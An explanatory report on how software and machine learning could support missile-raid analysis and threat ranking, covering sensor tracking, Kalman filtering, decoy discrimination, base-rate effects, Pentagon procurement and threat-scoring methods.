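# AI for ranking threats and analysing sensor data in large missile raids: what it can and cannot replace

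## What happens in a large missile raid, and who does the work

A missile raid is an attack in which many missiles or drones arrive close together in time. The defenders have minutes, sometimes less, to work out what the attacker has launched, where it will land and what to do about it. The first step, raid analysis, uses sensor data to establish how many objects there are, what they are, where they came from and where they will land. Threat ranking then orders the objects by how much harm each is likely to do. For decades crews have done both jobs with conventional software, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. The US Department of Defense now wants to use machine learning for both, meaning software that derives its rules from example data.

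Iran's attack on Israel on 13 April 2024 put this work under heavy strain, and the US Space Force, which runs America's missile-warning satellites, later let reporters interview the crews. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* reports that the attack involved about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones. A ballistic missile burns its rocket motor for the first minute or two, then coasts to its target along an arc. A cruise missile flies low and under power the whole way, like a small pilotless jet. One-way attack drones are slower than both and crash into the target with a warhead on board.

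### From launch to interception

The burning motor of a ballistic missile is so hot that an infrared satellite can detect it almost at once. A ground radar cannot detect the missile until it climbs above the radar's horizon. That delay may explain why some counts of Iran's second attack of 2024, on 1 October, gave 200 missiles while the Israeli military gave 180. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* argues that US satellites registered all 200 launches, and that about one missile in ten failed before it came within range of Israel's radars. This is an inference from officials' statements and videos of the launches, but it is plausible, and it would mean that both counts were correct.

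On 13 April the Space Force used two generations of satellite, the Defense Support Program of the 1970s and the newer Space-Based Infrared System, along with two kinds of long-range ground radar. It has since retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 1 October 2026). The Space Development Agency is building new satellites for low Earth orbit, and GAO, the congressional auditor, urged it in *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) to be more realistic about the risks to delivery. Cruise missiles and drones give off much less heat than a ballistic missile at launch, so defenders rely more on radars and aircraft against them.

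Software links successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. The crew or the software then infers the type of missile from the track, based on how hard the missile accelerates, how long its motor burns and how steeply it climbs. If the attacker uses decoys or a missile sheds its spent stages, the warheads must also be distinguished from everything else that is falling, a task called discrimination.

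A ballistic missile's track also gives a predicted impact point, because only gravity and air act on the missile after its motor cuts out (some newer warheads can manoeuvre, which makes the prediction unreliable). If we ignore the air and the curve of the Earth, a missile that finishes its burn at speed v and at the angle that carries it farthest has a range of R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the speed is squared, a 1 percent error in speed becomes a 2 percent error in range, or about 32 kilometres on a flight of 1,600. An early prediction therefore covers a wide area, which shrinks as more detections come in. A cruise missile or a drone can turn at any moment, so its track gives little more than a heading.

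Once the crew has a type and an impact area for each track, it can rank the threats. It places missiles headed for a city or an air base near the top of the list and those headed for open desert near the bottom.

The work then splits into missile warning, which means detecting launches and telling commanders and people at risk, and missile defence, which means shooting the missiles down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* (2025) reports that on 13 April the Space Force handled warning, while the Air Force and Navy did the American share of the shooting. Both jobs rely on the same tracks, but a mistake is more serious in missile defence. A base that takes shelter from a missile headed elsewhere loses a few minutes of work, while a battery that fires at it uses up an interceptor it may need a minute later.

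The United States built its missile-warning satellites to detect intercontinental missiles. Major General DeAnna Burt said in Air Force Times' *How the US plans to improve its missile warning satellites* (2021) that during the 1991 Gulf War the military found the satellites were more sensitive than it had realised and reworked their software for that war. Since then, she said, the purpose has been to give people at the bases "the most duck and cover time". In January 2020, when Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, some troops reached cover only seconds before the impacts.

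Warning data also cue the defences, giving a radar or an interceptor battery a place to look. On 13 April a coalition carried out the interceptions. *Coalition Air and Missile Defense* (McFeely, Giachinta and colleagues, 2024) credits US forces with shooting down more than 80 drones and at least six ballistic missiles, British, French and Jordanian aircraft with several drones, and Israel with most of the rest. Israel's own defences have an outer layer that intercepts missiles in space, a middle layer for short-range missiles or drones, and the Iron Dome system for smaller and slower targets. Somebody has to decide which interceptors to fire at which tracks, and how many to hold back. This decision, called weapon assignment, uses the threat ranking but is separate from it.

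Aircrews had to identify objects again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silver Star Airpower* (2025) describes the crew of an F-15E fighter whose radar returned one hit after another that night. Before treating the hits as missiles, the weapons officer, Captain Lacie Hester, used the jet's targeting camera to make sure they were not cars on the ground.

The last step is to check whether the interception worked, which the military calls battle damage assessment. During a raid, crews need this check to decide whether to fire again. Afterwards, it is used to calculate public success rates, which need careful reading. The United Arab Emirates said at first that it had detected 137 ballistic missiles on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, and had destroyed 132, while the other five fell in the sea. Binnie (2026) noted in *Iran conflict 2026* that this amounted to a claim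 of 100 percent success if the crews had deliberately let those five go. By 10 March the ministry's running total was 262 detected, with two impacts on land and 19 in the sea. That leaves 241 interceptions, which is 92 percent of all the missiles detected, or 99 percent excluding those that fell in the sea. The usual figure for April 2024 is 98 percent, which counts both the weapons that the defenders shot down and those that landed without effect.

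### The crew on 13 April 2024

The warning crews belonged to Mission Delta 4, the Space Force unit for missile warning, with people in the United States, Britain and Greenland. They knew that Iran had promised to retaliate for an Israeli airstrike in Syria, but not when. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a loudspeaker dinged three times and a new missile appeared on the screens at the start of each event, and about half a dozen people worked together on each track.

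A sergeant in the 2nd Space Warning Squadron described how the crew divided the work. Two junior members acted as data processors and called out what was on their screens. Two crew chiefs checked it and shouted back that they agreed. Another person moved between the chiefs to make sure everyone had the same understanding. An operator checked the missile's trajectory and profile, and a second experienced operator sitting alongside had to confirm that the missile was there and which area it was heading for. The crew had only just formed, so its members spoke almost every step aloud. The sergeant said that much of this goes unspoken in a crew that has worked together for a year.

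After the two-person check, the crew notified the Combined Space Operations Center in California, which alerts US and allied forces in danger. The major who ran current operations there remembered the raid as "sheer chaos". He said his team looked first for sites inside the risk area, then for personnel or ships that needed their own immediate call, and then at the overall state of the data. Iran was aiming at Israel, but US troops were stationed under the flight paths, so they got phone calls too.

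Other members of the service worked much closer to the fighting. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), an official Space Force profile, describes the work of Captain Olivia Lane, who was at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar that night. She and a Canadian Navy colleague staffed the space desk of the air operations centre, where she analysed the warning data and passed it to senior commanders.

### Why a hundred missiles are different from one

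Mission Delta 4's senior enlisted leader, Chief Master Sergeant Kyle Mullen, told the magazine that the process is the same however many missiles are coming. A larger raid does not allow more time for it. For a ballistic missile, the simplified physics used earlier gives an estimated coasting time of √(2R/g). Over the roughly 1,600 kilometres from Iran to Israel, that is about nine and a half minutes, plus a minute or two for the motor burn. The other figures below are also approximate, and those for cruise missiles and drones are the distance divided by a typical speed.

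| Weapon | Distance | Approximate flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic missile | 300 km | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Medium-range ballistic missile | 1,600 km | 10 to 12 minutes |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 10,000 km | 30 minutes |
| Cruise missile at 800 km/h | 1,600 km | 2 hours |
| One-way attack drone at 185 km/h | 1,600 km | 8 to 9 hours |

Suppose an attacker launches 100 medium-range missiles at about the same time, and the people under them need five minutes to reach shelter. The warning crews then have about six minutes for the whole raid, or 3.6 seconds per missile if they handle them one at a time. Even ten crews working in parallel would have only 36 seconds per missile for the reading, the second operator's check, the report and the phone call. An attacker can add to the crews' load by sending drones hours ahead, so that everything arrives at once and the screens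 are already full when the ballistic missiles appear. At an Air & Space Forces Association panel, recorded in *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats* (2025), Colonel Ernest Schmitt, who commanded Mission Delta 4, said that attackers with older missiles now use more of them and vary the timing.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*, the major from the California centre said that the work normally follows a script so that nobody misses a step, but that in a barrage there is no time to get through it. He also called data "a choke point", and his centre shortened its reports before the October attack. In *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy* (Davis, 2025), Lieutenant General Doug Schiess, who commanded the Space Force's operational component, said that the system delivered the warnings in April but "wasn't good enough", because they came with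 a delay. The head of the Missile Defense Agency, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, added that the attacks of 2024 were larger than the designers of these systems had planned for.

Raids have not got smaller since. CEPA, a Washington think tank, estimates that Iran fired 500 to 600 ballistic missiles during the twelve-day war of June 2025, and 600 to 700 in the first six days of the war that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that Iran had launched 500 ballistic missiles and more than 2,000 drones by the fourth day of the 2026 war. Russia has often launched 700 missiles and drones at Ukraine in a day. These are totals for a day or a campaign, and a single raid is smaller. The Emirati figure of 137 ballistic missiles in a day is probably the best guide to what one country's crews might face, since many of those missiles had only a short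 distance to fly. The numbers also vary widely. The Emirates' daily average over the following weeks was about nine, and on 5 June, according to CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, Iran fired seven ballistic missiles at Kuwait and Bahrain.

### Where the new tools would fit

The Pentagon is asking for tools that would take on raid analysis and threat ranking, the work between the first detection and the decision to warn or to fire. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a September 2026 request for alerts with confidence scores. Automation is not new in air defence. The US Army's Patriot batteries and the US Navy's Aegis ships, both in service since the 1980s, carry software that tracks targets, orders them by threat and can fire without a person approving each shot. Warning crews also have automated aids. DVIDS's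 *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile from the US military's media service, credits one operator with beating an automated task every time, resulting in faster and more accurate missile reports. The profile omits what the task was and how often she did it, so it is better evidence that the automation exists than that people outperform it.

The learned models are newer. In 2025 the Missile Defense Agency asked companies how they would add machine learning to the software its existing early-warning radars use to classify objects. MeriTalk's *MDA Seeks Input to Enhance Threat Identification Software* (2025) reports that the upgrade concerns the midcourse phase, the long coast between motor burnout and re-entry into the atmosphere, and that it should improve accuracy against missiles that carry countermeasures such as decoys.

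How much such a tool replaces depends partly on the role left to a person. A person may have to approve each action before the system takes it (a human in the loop), or the system may act unless a person stops it (a human on the loop). People mostly use these terms about firing, but they also apply to warning. The two-person check of April 2024 put two humans in the loop for every alert. A system that sent each alert itself and let an operator cancel it would put the human on the loop, but with 3.6 seconds per missile, the operator would have little chance to cancel anything.

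## How software turns sensor data into a picture of the raid

The September 2026 request that Military Times described came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. In the solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU wrote that existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart, tracking emerging threats and keeping their models of enemy weapons current. These problems arise at different stages of processing. The software first turns raw signals into detections and detections into tracks, then estimates what each object is and where it will come down.

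Engineers worked out most of these steps decades ago from physics and probability. Learned models can improve some of them more than others, but outsiders cannot easily tell by how much, because the public information on the American programmes described below includes promises of better speed and accuracy but no error rates.

### From raw signals to detections

An infrared warning satellite repeatedly measures the heat coming from the Earth, and software looks for spots that are brighter than their surroundings. Missile exhaust makes such spots, but so do wildfires, gas flares and sunlight on clouds. Engineers set a brightness threshold, and the software ignores anything fainter. Lowering the threshold catches weak sources that would otherwise be discarded, but it also lets in many more false detections. In the AFA panel discussion of March 2025, Colonel Robert Davis, who was in charge of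 buying the Space Force's warning satellites, guessed that the service discards 90 percent of its data every day. He wanted to use machine learning first to help operators and later to search the discarded data.

An older way to find faint objects is to add up the signal along a possible path through several images before deciding whether anything is there. Over 16 images, the signal from a real object becomes 16 times stronger, while random noise becomes only about four times stronger (the square root of 16), so the object stands out four times more clearly. This is difficult because there are so many possible paths to check. A model can learn from examples what a faint moving source looks like, which may greatly reduce the searching needed.

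False detections that happen to line up in successive images produce a false track. Northrop Grumman has developed a machine-learning filter to catch these, intended for the Space-Based Infrared System satellites. According to the defence-technology outlet C4ISRNET, Space Force crews deal with thousands of possible missile events a month, and a Northrop director said that more sensitive sensors bring more false tracks. The filter compares each track's speed, shape and altitude with those of real missiles and marks the ones that do not fit. The operator still makes the decision, so a wrong mark does not remove a real missile's track, but it could delay the response. If the filter wrongly marked 2 percent of real missiles, two missiles in a raid of 100 would be listed as likely false alarms, when operators would have very little time to check that list. Northrop expected to deliver the software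 in early 2025, but its description gave no figures for how many false tracks the filter removes or how many real missiles it wrongly marks.

### From detections to tracks

Once the software has a track for a missile, it uses the latest estimate of the missile's position and speed, along with the laws of motion, to predict where the next detection should appear. It then sets a region around that point, called a gate, large enough to contain, say, 99 percent of the missile's true detections. A detection inside the gate may belong to the track. If a detection falls outside every gate, it starts a new, tentative track, which the software confirms only when more detections follow.

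After matching a detection to a track, the software has two estimates of where the missile is, the prediction and the new measurement. Both contain errors. The usual way to combine them is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It moves the prediction part of the way towards the measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

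P is the variance of the prediction, which is the square of its typical error, and R is the variance of the measurement. If the software predicts an altitude of 100 kilometres with a typical error of 2 kilometres, and a radar measures 103 kilometres with a typical error of 1 kilometre, then P is 4, R is 1 and K is 0.8. The new estimate is 102.4 kilometres, with a typical error of about 0.9 kilometres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement. With a poor radar, K would be close to zero and the estimate would stay close to the prediction.

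This is a form of Bayesian filtering, which means revising a probability each time new evidence arrives. A real tracker does this for at least six numbers at once, three for position and three for velocity. A position measurement also corrects the speed estimate, because a missile detected ahead of its predicted position was probably flying faster than the software had estimated.

No method has a smaller average squared error than the Kalman filter when an object moves as the filter's equations assume and the errors follow a bell curve of known width. A learned model therefore has little to add while a missile coasts through space, but more when the motor is still burning or a weapon can turn. Conventional trackers handle those cases by running several filters side by side, one for each kind of motion, and giving most weight to whichever has best predicted the latest detections. A neural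 network trained on many flights might recognise a turn sooner, or set the Kalman gain, K, directly.

The drawback is that the later steps need P as well as the estimate. When a tracker understates its error, the gate becomes too small and a real detection can fall outside it. The software then starts a second track for the same missile and counts it twice. A conventional filter with badly chosen settings fails in the same way, so developers have to check both kinds against flights whose true path they know.

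### When missiles fly close together

Matching is easy if each gate contains one detection. When several missiles fly close together, their gates overlap and the software has to choose between several possible matchings. The table shows the number of possible matchings for a single scan, assuming as many detections as tracks. The last column allows for missed objects and false detections.

| Objects close together | Matchings if every detection is real | Matchings with misses and false detections |
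|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 34 |
| 5 | 120 | 1,546 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | about 235 million |

The possibilities multiply with each scan. Five objects that stay close together for three scans have 120 × 120 × 120 possible histories, or about 1.7 million, even if every detection is real.

A computer can quickly find the best matching of detections to tracks for one scan without listing every possibility, but that matching may be wrong. When two missiles cross on a radar screen, the two ways of continuing their tracks can look equally good, and only later detections show which is right. Multiple hypothesis tracking, a method from the 1970s, therefore keeps the rival matchings as separate hypotheses, gives each a probability and revises the probabilities as data come in. To keep the number of hypotheses manageable, the software merges similar ones and deletes unlikely ones, occasionally including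 the correct one.

The usual result is that two tracks swap objects. If the software had correctly identified one object as a warhead and the other as an empty rocket stage, each label is now attached to the wrong object. The screen still shows the right number of objects, and the crew has no obvious sign of the error.

Infrared satellites have a further matching problem, because one satellite measures the direction of a heat source but not its distance. Two satellites can locate the source where their lines of sight cross. With ten missiles burning at once, there are 100 ways to pair a line from one satellite with a line from the other, and only ten are correct. In most wrong pairs, the two lines pass far from each other, but when missiles launch from the same area, some wrong pairs pass close enough to suggest a missile where there is none.

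Learned models can help by scoring the rival matchings more accurately. A conventional tracker relies mainly on position and speed, while a neural network could also use the brightness of each source or the shape of its radar echo. It could learn from simulated raids how much weight to give each clue. This would let the software discard wrong hypotheses sooner, though the number of possible matchings would grow just as steeply.

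No software can fully make up for a sensor that cannot separate two objects. A radar beam half a degree wide is almost 9 kilometres across at a distance of 1,000 kilometres, and two objects inside it at the same distance from the radar can return one merged echo. DIU wants "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects even when the data are poor. In some cases the data will support only a low-confidence report, such as two objects or perhaps three.

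### What type of missile it is

A missile's infrared brightness changes in a characteristic way during its first minutes of flight. The exhaust spreads out as the air gets thinner, the signal drops when one stage burns out and rises again when the next ignites, and the signal ends when the last motor stops. The conventional way to identify the missile's type is to compare these changes with a stored profile for each known missile and choose the best fit.

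The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines how common each missile type is with how well it fits the data. Suppose type A burns for 65 seconds on average, with a typical variation of 4 seconds, and type B burns for 80, with a typical variation of 5. A satellite records a burn of 70 seconds. If both types were equally likely at the start, the probability of A is 81 percent. If intelligence shows that the enemy has four times as many of B as of A, the same burn makes the probability of A only 51 percent. An operator who sees only the final probability cannot tell how much of it came from the satellite data and how much from the intelligence estimate.

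The missile might also be a new type. Software that has profiles only for A and B will still split 100 percent of the probability between them, unless its designers added a category for unknown missiles. Outdated threat models can cause this error, which is why DIU wants a tool that continuously updates its models of weapon performance. Quick updates carry some risk, though, because one badly tracked missile could distort the profile that the software applies to the next.

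A neural network can analyse the whole brightness curve and the trajectory together, and find differences between missiles that engineers had not thought to list. But it needs many examples, and recordings of foreign missiles are scarce and mostly secret. Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs To Bridge Tech Gaps* reports that the Space Force's infrared software laboratory in Colorado has tried to ease this shortage by producing unclassified synthetic data for developers, and that Outside Analytics won a $25 million order to let nearly 40 participants run their software on classified data. At a sister laboratory, a University of Colorado researcher wrote an algorithm that finds launches in public weather-satellite images within minutes. The algorithm gives companies real launches to practise on, but it would be of little use for warning because a short-range missile can land within five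 minutes.

The Space Force, and the Air Force before it, have paid for missile-typing software several times. Monch's *USAF Looks to Improving Automated Target Recognition* describes an Air Force contract for Decisive Analytics to detect and type targets with machine learning at the same laboratory. ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Receives Space Force OPIR Data Exploitation Technology Transition Contract* reports a later contract with Lockheed Martin for algorithms that type and characterise missiles using the next generation of infrared satellites. Both announcements describe planned work.

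*The Guardian's Edge*, from Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying organisation, mentions an application that could help missile-warning operators "instantly determine" which type they are tracking. It gives this as an example of what specialised AI could include, so the application seems to be an idea rather than a tool in service. The laboratory's aim was more modest. Major Ana Clark, who led it, told Payload that she wanted a "virtual operator" to take over low-priority items so that people could concentrate on the important ones.

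### Which objects are warheads

In space, a warhead, the empty rocket body that released it and any decoys follow almost the same path whatever their weight, because there is no air to slow the lighter ones. A warhead-shaped balloon can therefore keep pace with a real warhead for most of the flight.

Radar can detect other differences. A tumbling rocket body returns an echo that rises and falls, while a steadily spinning warhead returns a more regular one. A radar that transmits over a wide band of frequencies can also measure an object's length. The finest detail it can resolve along its line of sight is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of one gigahertz resolves about 15 centimetres. Air resistance eventually reveals light decoys by slowing them more than warheads, but by then little time is left. Under the simplified physics of the previous section,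 a missile with a range of 1,600 kilometres falls through the last 80 kilometres in about half a minute.

Machine learning is well suited to classifying these echoes because the differences are subtle and each object produces plenty of data. In 2025 the Missile Defense Agency asked industry for ideas for this task. Better sensors may help as much as better software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* describes a DIU notice from February 2026 seeking low-cost sensors that can tell decoys from real threats, with a demonstration in orbit within two years.

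How useful a classifier is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of objects that are warheads before anyone examines them. Imagine one that flags 95 percent of warheads and 10 percent of decoys. (Decoys here include debris and spent stages.) If 20 percent of the objects are warheads, the probability that a flagged object is a warhead is

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.70

If only 5 percent are warheads, the same calculation gives 0.33, so two out of three flags are false even though the classifier has not changed. The next table applies this calculation to two raids with ten warheads each and gives the average result over many such raids.

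| | 50 objects | 200 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads flagged | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Decoys flagged | 4 | 19 |
| Warheads missed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that a flagged object is a warhead | 0.70 | 0.33 |

The classifier misses an average of half a warhead per raid. If its errors are independent, it will miss at least one of the ten in about 40 percent of raids (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a crew that ignored every unflagged object would let through whatever it missed.

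In the larger raid, raising the detection rate from 95 to 99 percent increases the probability that a flag is correct only from 0.33 to 0.34. Cutting the share of decoys flagged from 10 to 2 percent increases it from 0.33 to 0.71. If the crew instead adds a second sensor of the same quality and counts only the objects that both sensors flag, the probability rises to 0.83, but the expected share of warheads missed almost doubles, to about one in ten. That calculation assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, but a decoy with the right shape and temperature might fool both.

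The crew will rarely know the base rate during a raid. They have to estimate it from intelligence and earlier attacks, and the attacker can change it by adding decoys. A probability on the screen therefore depends on an assumed mix of objects, and a score that was well calibrated for one mix may be badly wrong for another.

### Where it will land

The software predicts an impact point by applying the laws of motion to the latest estimate of position and velocity. It also calculates how uncertainty in that estimate spreads the possible impact points over an area, which is usually longer than it is wide. In the earlier example of a 1,600-kilometre flight, a 1 percent error in speed moves the impact point 32 kilometres along the line of flight, while a half-degree error in heading moves it only 14 kilometres to one side. A small error in the climb angle hardly matters if the missile flies at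 the angle that carries it farthest, but on a flatter path that starts at 30 degrees, a one-degree error changes the range by about 2 percent.

A low early score may mean that a missile is harmless, or only that its predicted impact point is still uncertain. Take a missile predicted to land at the centre of a city with a radius of 10 kilometres. If the typical errors in that prediction are 32 kilometres along the missile's path and 14 kilometres across it, the probability that the missile will land inside the city is only about 10 percent. Once more detections have cut both errors to 3 kilometres, the probability is over 99 percent. A crew that dismisses missiles with low scores in the first minute could therefore dismiss one that is going to hit the city.

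Physics already predicts most of the path of a missile that coasts all the way, so a learned model can improve little except the forecast for the last part of the flight, where air resistance and tumbling matter. It could learn corrections from past flights that radars tracked nearly to the ground. A model could improve the forecast more for a glider or a cruise missile, whose path depends on what the attacker programmed. It can learn where earlier weapons of the same type tended to turn, but this does not help if the attacker picks a new route. Often the most that the software can reliably show is a map of the places such a weapon can still reach.

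### What DIU asked for

DIU wants a single tool to combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. The tool should display new data within five seconds of receiving them, and preferably within two. A missile with a range of 1,600 kilometres flies about 20 kilometres in five seconds and 8 in two, so either delay is tolerable for warning. However, these limits don't include any delay between the sensor and the tool.

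The usual flow of data would be 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times the normal load. The bursts will presumably come when many things happen at once, as in a raid, so a tool that runs smoothly under the normal load could fall behind in a raid. DIU requires the tool to handle the bursts. Proof of a delay under two seconds at the full burst rate would count in a bidder's favour but is not required.

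Each alert must carry a confidence score, an explanation and a record of the data behind it. DIU sets no accuracy threshold, such as a minimum share of missiles detected or a maximum share of false alerts, but evidence that a tool is faster and more accurate than existing systems also counts in a bidder's favour. Bidders must document their models and their training and test data so that the government can evaluate them. They must also build on open standards, which let other software connect to the tool without requiring the company to publish its code. Military Times instead reported a demand for an open-source system.

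The alerts must work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, and fully automatically, with the tool passing its results directly to other machines. DIU does not specify which tasks should be handled in which way. It matters a lot whether the automatic part only sorts satellite images or also alerts a missile battery. An automatic process also needs a threshold score above which it acts, and the two raids in the decoy example show how a threshold that works against one mix of objects can fail against another.

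Bids for the Synthesis Engine were due on 24 September 2026, and DIU does not appear to have announced a winner by early December. It did announce awards for another Space Force project, Project Hydra. DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026) reports that Anduril, DRS Raft and Snowflake will build prototypes to connect the service's existing ground systems. Hydra is mainly about moving data between those systems, although Snowflake also promises AI-driven analysis. A successful Synthesis Engine prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition, so the prototype trials may be the government's best opportunity to insist on measured error rates.

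### What is in service and what companies have announced

The Space Force already has new software, called FORGE, for its warning satellites. The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted the data-processing part for operations on 23 September 2025, according to Space Operations Command. In Space Systems Command's announcement, officers credit it with more accurate messages, longer tracking and faster detection, but they give no figures. They also do not mention machine learning, so FORGE is evidence that the service can replace its ground software but may offer little evidence about learned models. FORGE's open design could make such models easier to add. *Think fast* (Oxford, 2024) reports Raytheon's claim that FORGE's underlying framework can accept new applications much as a phone does.

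Industry partnerships are at an earlier stage. Military Times cited the agreement between BAE Systems and Scale AI as an example of AI for missile defence, but the companies' own statements do not mention missile defence. BAE Systems (2026) describes AI for military platforms in general and software that helps crews recognise targets. Scale AI (2026) says the partners train this software on simulated scenes with blocked sightlines and difficult terrain, which sounds more like ground combat. Military Embedded Systems' *Agentic AI capabilities to be integrated into defense platforms by BAE Systems* (2026) lists combat vehicles and deterrence programmes among the intended uses. The techniques might also work on radar and infrared data, but the companies have not claimed this.

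Northrop Grumman and the software company Camgian announced a partnership in July 2026. In a statement of 10 September, Camgian (2026) wrote that the two companies "intend to apply" its Reactor software to the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects the US Army's air-defence radars and launchers. WebWire's *Tested and Trusted*, a company release, reports that IBCS completed its 34th successful missile flight test in July 2026. Those tests support the claim that IBCS can link sensors and weapons, but they are not evidence that Reactor works. Camgian illustrates Reactor with an imagined attack by drones, a cruise missile and a ballistic missile.

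Camgian also writes that connecting the sensor feeds is now "a solved problem" and that the difficulty is deciding how to act on them. That is hard to reconcile with DIU's complaint the same month that existing tools cannot reliably separate objects that fly close together. Camgian may be right about connections within one air-defence system, where IBCS has done well in tests. But a connected feed can still contain duplicate tracks, swapped labels and decoys marked as warheads, and threat-ranking software will carry those errors into its rankings.

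## How a probabilistic threat ranking is computed

Threat-ranking software combines the results of earlier steps for each track, such as the missile type, the chance that the object is a warhead and the predicted impact area, into a single number. It then sorts the tracks by that number. Designers must first decide what the number should measure, and some of its inputs come from people rather than sensors.

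### Capability, intent and opportunity

Military researchers usually divide threat into capability and intent. Roux and van Vuuren's 2007 review of software for ground-based air defence, *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, defines capability as the ability to damage the defended assets (the things a commander has decided to protect) and intent as the will to damage them. Capability is fairly easy to assess from an aircraft's type, weapons and distance. Nobody can measure intent directly, so the operator or the software has to infer it from signs such as heading, altitude, evasive flying or the use of a fire-control radar.

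Some researchers add opportunity, which roughly means being in a position to do the harm. The textbook chapter *Threat Analysis* treats intent, capability and opportunity as a triad. But the terms are not settled. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) uses "opportunity" to mean capability and intent combined.

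Intent is easier to judge for ballistic missiles. The attacker chooses the target before launch, and a warhead that cannot manoeuvre cannot be redirected, so its predicted impact point can largely be used as a proxy for intent. Capability depends on whether the object is a live warhead and how powerful it is, and opportunity depends on whether its path ends near anything valuable. Cruise missiles and drones can change course, so the intent behind them is as hard to judge as it is for aircraft.

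Roux and van Vuuren list three reasons why threat evaluation is hard to model. The evidence may be scattered over a wide area and a long time, it comes in many forms that nobody can list in advance, and there are no good models of how human intentions lead to actions. Tracking is easier to model because physics limits where the next detection can appear, whereas a clue to a drone's target might come from a radio message intercepted two days earlier.

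### Four ways to score a track

The simplest method uses fixed rules. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) proposed a system for use against aircraft that runs simple and complex models side by side. Its simplest models are flags, which are either on or off. One flag comes on when an aircraft enters a prohibited zone, and another when its speed moves too far from its own recent average. Flags require very little knowledge of the enemy, but they cannot rank one flagged aircraft above another. In a raid of 100 missiles, most of the flags would come on at once.

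Other fixed rules use geometry to produce a score between 0 and 1. A common one uses the time an aircraft would need to reach an asset. Another takes the cosine of the angle between the aircraft's course and the direction of the asset, which is 1 if the aircraft is flying straight at the asset, 0.5 if it is 60 degrees off and 0 if it is flying at a right angle. The cosine is useful for a nearby aircraft, but hardly at all for a missile 1,000 kilometres away. From that distance, the directions to two assets 30 kilometres apart differ by less than two degrees, so a missile flying straight at either asset would score above 0.999 for both.

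An operator who doubts a geometric score can check it with a map and a ruler. The main weakness of fixed rules is that they cover only the situations their designers foresaw. Steinberg (2006), in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, made a similar point about software that compares observations with stored templates, which works only for the scenes in its library. He considered software far more robust, though also more complex, when it builds and tests possible explanations as it runs.

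Fuzzy logic replaces the sharp cut-offs in such rules with grades between 0 and 1. Suppose a rule says "if the missile is fast and its impact point is near an asset, the threat is high". If "near" means within 25 kilometres, an impact point 24 kilometres away counts fully, but one 26 kilometres away does not count at all. A fuzzy system could instead let "near" fall steadily from 1 at the asset to 0 at 50 kilometres, so that 20 kilometres gets a grade of 0.6. If the missile's speed gets 0.8 for "fast", the system usually takes the smaller of the two grades, so the threat is high to a degree of 0.6. Experts write the rules and choose the grades, so the system needs no record of past attacks, and an operator can look up which rules applied. But the number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. With three categories per input, five inputs give 243 combinations and ten give 59,049.

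Mei (2013) explains in *Air Defense Threat Evaluation using Fuzzy Bayesian Classifier* that probability usually measures randomness, while a grade of membership measures fuzziness. In the example, the grade of 0.6 describes how well the word "near" fits a distance of 20 kilometres, not a 60 percent chance, and it would be the same if the impact point were known exactly. Researchers have proposed ways to convert between the two, but multiplying a raw fuzzy grade by an asset's value does not give an expected loss.

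A Bayesian network is a diagram in which boxes stand for uncertain facts, such as a weapon's type, route and target, and arrows show which facts affect which others. Each box has a table of probabilities. When an observation comes in, the software uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities across the diagram. For example, if a cruise missile is equally likely to be heading for an air base or a power station, and it makes a turn that is three times as likely on the way to the air base, the odds change from 1:1 to 3:1 and the probability of the air base rises to 75 percent. If one sensor has no data, the network uses data from the others. However, if two radars report the same turn and the designers treated their reports as independent, the software will count the turn twice and arrive at odds of 9:1, or 90 percent.

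An operator can trace how each report changed the probability, but may not know where the figures in the tables came from, such as the estimates of how often the enemy uses each route or weapon. Roux and van Vuuren's most advanced model has the same difficulty. For every combination of aircraft, weapon and attack profile, it multiplies the probabilities that the aircraft will attack, that the attack will hit, and that a hit will put the asset out of action. They warned that the results depend on detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and doctrine, and suggested running the model in the background until it detected a hostile pattern.

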